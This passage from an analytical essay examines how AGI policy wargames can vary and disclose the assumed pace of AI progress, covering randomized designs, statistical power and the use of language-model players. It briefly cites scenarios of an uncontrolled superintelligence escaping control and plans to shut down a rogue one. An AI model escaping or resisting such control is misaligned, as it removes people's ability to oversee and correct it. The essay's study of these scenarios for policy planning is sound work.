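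People who heard the same briefing in this exercise gave different advice, which is evidence against the objection that players merely repeat the briefing. The scenario also presents its dates as claims by China and a company, so participants had to judge whether they were credible. A player who thought China would miss its target by years could presumably say so without spoiling the exercise.

Still, the briefing may have narrowed the disagreement. Somebody who privately thinks AGI is thirty years away has little reason to mention it in a meeting about a 12-month programme. Organisers could check by having participants write down, before and after the briefing, what they mean by AGI, when they expect it, and how long AI would then need to get far beyond humans. If the answers were closer together after the briefing, some of what looked like participants' own belief would have come from the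 exercise's premise. Organisers could also use the answers to see when a group had agreed on a policy while its members had different technologies in mind.

### Can a government decide before the next capability arrives?

Girven presents RAND's series as a way to ask whether human institutions can learn faster than the technologies they build. An exercise with a fixed pace can test only how fast the institutions learn.

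Suppose, again with invented figures, that after a company announces a powerful new model, officials need three weeks to have it tested, five weeks to consult other agencies and four weeks to agree terms with the company. The response takes 12 weeks. If the company's next big advance comes after six months, the government has about 14 weeks to spare. If it comes after two months, the terms apply to a model that the company has already replaced. Organisers could fairly report that a response would take about 12 weeks, mostly for consultation and negotiation, because that estimate came from the players. They could not fairly report that governments are too slow for AGI, because that result depends on the two-month gap, which the writers chose.

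Even the 12 weeks would need checking, because a two-hour meeting is a poor measure of how long things take in practice. Ten players who agree in 50 minutes might need a month if each had to deal with a legal department and a rival agency. But officials work through the night in a real emergency, which could shorten that time.

Exercises are better at finding steps that are missing altogether. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down the riskiest machines, but they did not know which machines those were, whether the government could coordinate a shutdown, or how it would work with the companies that owned them. They also thought the United States had not done the planning. The danger to the machines came from the briefing, but the players knew from their own jobs that the government lacked a procedure. That gap would cause delays whether the AI improved daily or once a year.

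That fits PolicyEd's view that wargames are good for understanding how and why an outcome came about, rather than predicting it. So a note that "the group ran out of time" is much less useful than a note that it spent 20 minutes trying to work out who had the authority to enter a data centre. Organisers could also copy Kwa's sketch of a METR project and ask officials to list every step of their response and how many days each would take. Somebody could then compare the list with records of real decisions.

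Girven also hopes to learn how the quality of decisions changes as technology accelerates, but that would require running the same scenario at more than one speed.

### What would players do to speed AI up or slow it down?

Participants in Two Moonshots argued about what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they suggested giving the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI itself also wanted to counter China's progress.

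The worry that players are repeating the briefing is more serious for lists of popular measures. In the Day After format, fictional staffs present the players with courses of action, so a popular measure may have come from RAND's writers. To learn which measures officials would think of unprompted, organisers need to record which ones were already on the staff's list, or leave the list out of some runs. Arguments against a measure are less likely to come from the script. Predd and colleagues report that players weighed helping American AI development against the risk of destabilising relations with China, and that their answer depended on how much they valued being first.

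No exercise of this kind can show how many months a measure would gain. In a RAND-style exercise, the second turn arrives on schedule whatever the players decided in the first, so their energy policy is never tested. Even in a game with freer play, someone on the control team would have to invent the policy's effect. War on the Rocks warns that games cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform, and the effect of a new energy law is no easier to predict.

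A facilitator can check whether the measures officials recommend fit the exercise's premise about pace. A power station that takes four years to build would open three years after China's deadline. An official who recommends building one must doubt the deadline, expect the race to continue after somebody reaches AGI, or have overlooked the timing. The facilitator can ask which it is and learn something about the official's view of pace. Access to classified data might take only weeks to arrange, so a recommendation to grant it is consistent with almost any view.

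METR's game suggests some less obvious ways for a government to slow AI development. Kwa expects some organisations to come under enormous competitive pressure to streamline review and run experiments faster. If he is right, a government could slow development by stopping companies from shortening those steps. When coding takes months, outsiders can review a company's plans during the coding, so a compulsory two-week review may not delay the project. Once coding takes hours, the same review delays the project by nearly two weeks.

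That conclusion comes from people who test AI models, and people who build them may wait for different things, such as computing power. Kwa would like to run a version of the game about AI research and development, partly because its results could inform forecasts of how fast AI will improve. This need not be circular, because the players would be estimating how much a 200-hour AI speeds up AI research, an input that forecasters now supply largely from their own judgement. The forecasters would still need another source for when a 200-hour AI will arrive.

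## How can a design treat AI capability as uncertain?

Designers can run an exercise at more than one pace of AI progress by writing matched scenarios, which share a crisis, a cast and most of their wording and differ only in how quickly the AI improves.

It is hard to vary only the speed of AI progress, because a change of speed also changes either how capable the AI is at each turn or how long players have to prepare. Suppose a hostile state's hacking AI has a time horizon of 10 hours in turn 1, and that the horizon doubles every 12 months in the slow version and every three months in the fast one. If turn 2 comes six months later in both, the slow group faces an AI with a 14-hour horizon and the fast group one with a 40-hour horizon. If turn 2 instead opens when the horizon reaches 40 hours, both groups face the same AI, but the slow group has had two years to prepare and the fast group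 six months. Designers can therefore fix the calendar to see how officials respond to a stronger AI, or fix the AI's ability to see what they do with more time.

Two published sets of scenarios vary the pace of AI progress, but neither varies it alone. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five written scenarios that vary whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings. They are texts for testing policies, not records of play. Twenty experts advised on the drafts, and CFG chose not to say how likely each scenario was.

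The two endings of its slowest scenario, Plateau, come close to isolating the effect of faster AI progress. In both, a fictional company stakes its future on one huge training run in 2027. In one ending the run disappoints and investment dries up, while in the other it works and progress picks up again. But in the faster ending, a rival also releases a similar model for anyone to download, others remove its safeguards, and hackers use it. A reader who finds that ending more alarming can't tell how much of the alarm is due to faster progress and how much to the rival's release.

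CFG started from nine yes-or-no questions about the future, which allow 512 combinations, and discarded the combinations it found implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because it thought slower AI would not become enough of a security priority to start one. That may be right, but an exercise could test it, and people who use only these scenarios will see rivalry rise with the speed of AI progress because CFG built that assumption into them.

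*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on the other set, which was used in a workshop rather than a wargame. In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's cabinet, gathered about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa. They spent a day discussing five versions of 2030, from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls.

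The Ottawa scenarios differed in pace, but also in how controllable the AI was and how many leading developers there were. The stall and the scenario in which AI stops just short of AGI are the closest match, since both assume many developers and fairly controllable systems. Participants thought that even stalled AI would transform national security as more people adopted it, so some of their worries did not depend on further progress. Comparing the stall with the uncontrolled superintelligence scenario is much less informative about the effect of pace, because an AI that escapes control might be dangerous however quickly it was developed.

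### Assigning groups to speeds at random

Even when two scenarios differ only in the speed of AI progress, comparing them can mislead if finance officials play the slow one and air force officers play the fast one, because the players' backgrounds could explain any difference in results. Assigning the speeds at random makes the groups alike on average, so a large, consistent difference between them is probably due to the speed. Researchers already use random assignment in wargames about other technologies.

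*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams. Some teams had a cyberattack that could stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons, some knew the enemy had one against them, some were in both positions, and some were in neither. In the more intense of two scenarios, 21% of the teams that had only the attack used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of those in both positions. No team without the attack did.

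AGI exercises could borrow two features of that game. The players' actions in the first scenario had no effect on the second, so no umpire could favor one group over another. The designers also made the cyberattack far more effective than a real one would probably be. If it had made no difference to the players, a weak attack couldn't have been the reason. An AGI exercise could similarly compare very different speeds of progress, such as a doubling every two months and a doubling every two years. Without adjudication, however, players can't slow the AI down.

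The pace of AI progress might not matter much to players' decisions. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 48 teams of security experts a crisis near Taiwan and randomly varied the accuracy of an AI-enabled weapon and the training of its crew. Neither had a detectable effect on the teams' choices, although China's behaviour did. If officials also made much the same decisions whether AI capability doubled every three months or every 12, lessons from an exercise with a fixed pace would be more likely to hold at other paces.

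Sending officials a questionnaire about each speed of AI progress could save organisers time, but people don't always do what they say they would. *Evidence of the unthinkable* studied tailored nuclear weapons, such as low-yield ones, using both a wargame called SIGNAL and a survey based on scenarios from it. In the survey, the weapons seemed to make escalation more likely, but the effect was weaker in the game.

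### Hiding the speed from the players

Real officials will not know how fast AI is about to improve. To reproduce this uncertainty, the facilitator can secretly roll a die before play, with one or two meaning slow progress, three or four medium, and five or six fast. The players know the three possibilities and have to work out which one applies from test scores, intelligence reports and company announcements, some of them misleading.

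This lets organisers see what information the players ask for, how long they wait before acting, and whether they react sensibly to what they learn. Suppose a leaked test score shows a big jump in 80% of fast games, 50% of medium ones and 20% of slow ones. If the three speeds are equally likely at the start, a group that sees the leak should put the chance of fast progress at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2), or about 53%. A group that orders air strikes because it is sure of fast progress has overreacted, even if the die roll did make the game a fast one.

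Uncertainty can itself also change how players behave. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, researchers randomly split 29 experienced national security professionals into two groups facing the same nuclear-armed rival. One group had an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, and the other did not know them. The groups began with similar strategies. After the rival launched large conventional strikes in the third round, the players without the estimate chose more aggressive military responses, though none crossed the nuclear threshold.

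The players talked to each other, so one persuasive person could have swayed a whole group, and there were very few groups. Still, if games that hide the pace of AI progress produce more wars than games that disclose it, the secrecy may be the cause. Organisers who hide the pace should therefore disclose it to some groups, also chosen at random, and compare the results.

A further example comes from *Wargames as Data* (2023), which describes a cyber crisis game that more than 250 people have played, using four different briefing packets. The table compares all of these examples. (The AI Futures Project's variants are a different case, since they changed the governments and left the default pace alone.)

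| Example | Played or written | What differed | Did pace vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG's five scenarios | Written | Speed, concentration of development and several other things | Yes, but not alone |
| The CIGI and Privy Council Office workshop | Discussed in groups | Speed, controllability and number of leading developers | Yes, but not alone |
| Schneider and colleagues | Played | Cyberattacks on nuclear command, and vulnerability to them | No |
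| Lamparth and colleagues | Played | An AI weapon's accuracy, its crew's training and China's behaviour | No |
| SIGNAL | Played | Tailored nuclear weapons | No |
| CSIS | Played | Whether players knew the rival's AI capabilities | No |
| The game in *Wargames as Data* | Played | Whether a cyberattack began the crisis, and whether players could launch one | No |

### Branches that players trigger

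In a branching exercise, the writers prepare several versions of the next turn, and the players' decisions determine which one they get. For example, a group that cuts off a rival's chip supply might get the version in which the pace of AI progress halves. The technology tree in *Intelligence Rising* is a looser form of this, in which dice as well as players' choices affect what happens. The pace of AI progress varied between those games, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge small differences in how facilitators decided questions such as whether a company was nationalised or an advanced AI was safe.

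Branches help show whether players look for a way to slow AI and are willing to use it, but they are a poor guide to whether slowing AI helps, because groups choose their own branches. If the groups that cut off chip supplies fight fewer wars, slower AI may have given them time to negotiate, or they may already have been more careful.

A die roll can separate these explanations. Whenever a group cuts off the chips, the facilitator rolls to decide whether AI progress slows. The organisers can then compare groups that made the same choice but differ, by chance, in whether progress slowed. They still have to assume the size of the slowdown.

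A branching scenario soon becomes a burden to write. Two options at each of five decisions produce 32 endings, so writers usually have to merge some branches. They should keep the branches in which AI progress slows separate from those in which it doesn't, or the players' choice will have no effect on pace.

### Asking players for probabilities

Before and after a game, organisers can ask each player to divide 100% probability between slow, medium and fast progress in real AI. If the speed of the game's AI is hidden, players can separately estimate it after each turn. Organisers can score these estimates against the die roll, which measures how well players read the clues but not how well they forecast real AI.

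The questions need to ask for probabilities. CSIS had players in its game rate the risk of their military responses from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large nuclear attack on civilians). This scale is quick to fill in, but a 4 doesn't mean twice the risk of a 2. It also leaves no good number for a player who expects no escalation but fears a small chance of nuclear war.

Real-world estimates of the pace of AI progress are most useful for weighting the games' results. Suppose an emergency plan works in 25% of fast games, 50% of medium ones and 75% of slow ones. If the games are realistic, a player who thinks the probabilities of these speeds are 20%, 50% and 30% should expect the plan to work about 53% of the time. A player who thinks they are 60%, 30% and 10% should expect about 38%.

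Readers can also use their own probabilities and change them later. *AI 2027*'s forecasters moved their dates several times in 19 months. After each change, organisers with results for three speeds would only have needed to redo the calculation, rather than run a new exercise as they would have with results for only one speed.

### Policies that hold up at several speeds

Officials may not need to know how fast AI will progress if they can find a policy that works reasonably well at any speed. Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort their recommendations by how many scenarios they would help in. "No regrets" measures, such as better detection of new pathogens and stronger defences against cyberattacks, should help in most or all of them. "Necessary bets", such as an emergency plan for shutting down a rogue superintelligence, mainly address the risks of one scenario.

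They suggest pursuing both kinds now, because sudden advances are possible and the burden of preparing is small compared with the danger. That works for an emergency plan, but some of the measures conflict. The list for stalled AI includes removing regulations to speed up adoption, while the list for AI just short of AGI includes international limits on overall adoption, if needed. A government can prepare both policies but can't carry them out at the same time, so it still has to judge which future it is in.

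The lists also come from discussion, and an exercise could test them. For example, organisers could run eight games each with fast, medium and slow AI progress. A new licensing law might work in one fast game, six medium ones and all eight slow ones, 15 in total. A shutdown plan might work in four fast games, five medium ones and five slow ones, 14 in total. The law would do slightly better overall, but a government that mainly fears fast progress should prefer the plan.

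A measure can also pass at every speed of AI progress because it is too vague for the exercise to show it failing. "Improve information sharing" would probably pass any such test, so players should have to specify who will share what with whom, and how soon.

### What 24 runs can show

Suppose an organiser wants to compare three speeds of AI progress and two military effects, with an AI cyberattack disabling the enemy's fleet for either a day or a month. That makes six combinations, so running each one four times takes 24 runs.

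RAND's first 52 runs averaged about 27 player-hours each, so 24 runs would take about 650 player-hours. At two hours a session, that would require roughly 320 players if nobody plays twice. RAND could manage this, but a small non-profit might struggle.

Suppose the organiser decides in advance to record only whether each group asks China for help in the first turn. All four groups with one combination ask, and none of the four with another do. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives the chance (the *p*-value) of a split at least this lopsided if the combination made no difference. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight groups ask, and only two of them put all four in the same combination. The *p*-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, which is below the 0.05 threshold researchers usually use.

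The organiser learns almost nothing from a result of three groups out of four against one out of four, even though the difference looks big. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight groups between the two conditions, 34 give a result at least that lopsided, so *p* is about 0.49.

The design is not as weak as this suggests, because each run can count towards more than one comparison. Eight runs use each speed and 12 use each military effect. The table is calculated for a very large difference, in which 75% of groups on one side of a comparison would ask China for help and 25% on the other side would.

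| Comparison | Runs on each side | *p* if the results are exactly 75% and 25% | Chance of getting *p* below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination against another | 4 | 0.49 | 10% |
| One speed against another | 8 | 0.13 | 41% |
| One military effect against the other | 12 | 0.04 | 61% |

Even with a difference this large, the organiser would probably miss the effect of speed. Pooling the runs also assumes that speed matters about equally under both military effects, and four runs per combination are too few to check this.

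A better use of the same 24 runs would be to drop the medium speed and do 12 runs at each of the other two. About 20 runs at each speed would raise the chance of detecting the difference above 80%. Three speeds would then require 60 runs and about 1,600 player-hours, only slightly more than RAND used for its first 52 runs.

Organisers also need to avoid testing every outcome they recorded. If they compare ten unrelated outcomes at the 0.05 level, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck can be as high as 40%. Finding no significant difference in 24 runs is also no evidence that officials would act the same whatever the pace of AI progress.

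### Can AI players supply the missing runs?

Language models can supply extra runs quickly and on modest hardware. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* reports that Snow Globe took under a minute on a consumer graphics card to finish an exercise that might take a small group of people 20 minutes or more.

Its developers also simulated a territorial dispute between two fictional countries 20 times under each of three conditions. War broke out once when both AI leaders were doves, four times when one was a hawk, and 14 times when both were hawks. The difference between four and 14 is unlikely to be luck (Fisher's test, *p* about 0.004), but the difference between one and four could easily be (*p* about 0.34). The developers warn against trusting the raw probabilities.

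More runs would settle the second comparison for the model. With 1,000 runs at each of two speeds, even a difference between 50% and 45% would be statistically significant. An organiser could then be very confident that speed affects how this language model plays a president, but would have learned nothing about how it affects real presidents.

Lamparth and colleagues compared AI-simulated teams with their human ones. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 matched the human frequencies statistically on 16, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The AI teams rarely disagreed in their discussions, and describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. (It did make a difference to be a dove or a hawk in Snow Globe, so the set-up matters.)

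GPT-3.5's decisions changed with the training of the weapon's crew, while the human teams' decisions did not. This is the most worrying result for anyone testing speeds, because an organiser who had used only that model would have reported an effect that the people didn't show. The choice of model can also bias a game. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* reports that a small model often favoured diplomacy even when this didn't fit the character it was playing.

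All these models are now very old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better ones to hold more realistic discussions. Newer models may have a different problem, because their training data probably includes *AI 2027* and similar stories, which could influence how they play, just as reading them might influence a human player. Running 1,000 games with one model doesn't remove this influence, since the same habits affect every game.

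AI players also lack knowledge that officials gain from their jobs, such as which agency can't be reached by phone at weekends. Officials get no practice from a game in which all the players are AI.

AI runs are still useful as a rehearsal. An organiser could try ten speeds with several models, find the speeds at which the models' decisions start to change, and use those speeds in the human runs. The models should first replay some games that people have already played, to check whether they respond to the same things as people. A shortcut is to keep the players' actions and dice rolls fixed, as Epstein did when he changed the umpire, and change only the speed. This would show which outcomes depend directly on pace, but not how people would have adapted to it.

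### What a report should disclose

Readers of any exercise need to know when it assumes the AI arrives, how fast the AI improves and how long its military effects take. CFG sets a good example by publishing numbers. The largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in its slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in its fastest, with growth slowing in both.

They also need to know who chose the dates. CFG names the experts it consulted, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and the Canadian report's two authors. This overlap is not improper, but if the three organisations' scenarios agree, readers should not count them as three independent opinions.

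If umpires made rulings, the report should identify the few that decided the result. It should also list what the organisers did not vary, because a finding that holds at three speeds may still depend on something that was the same in every run. For the 24-run design, the disclosure could be as short as this invented one:

> The AI reaches a 40-hour time horizon in March 2028 in the fast version, September 2028 in the medium version and September 2029 in the slow version. Our three scenario writers chose these dates, though one of them thought all three were too early. Players could not change the dates. The umpire ruled that China would answer a request for help within a day and that disconnecting ports would stop the attack, and these two rulings decided most endings. We did not vary the number of leading companies, the AI's goals or the defenders' tools. Nearly all the players worked in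 Washington.
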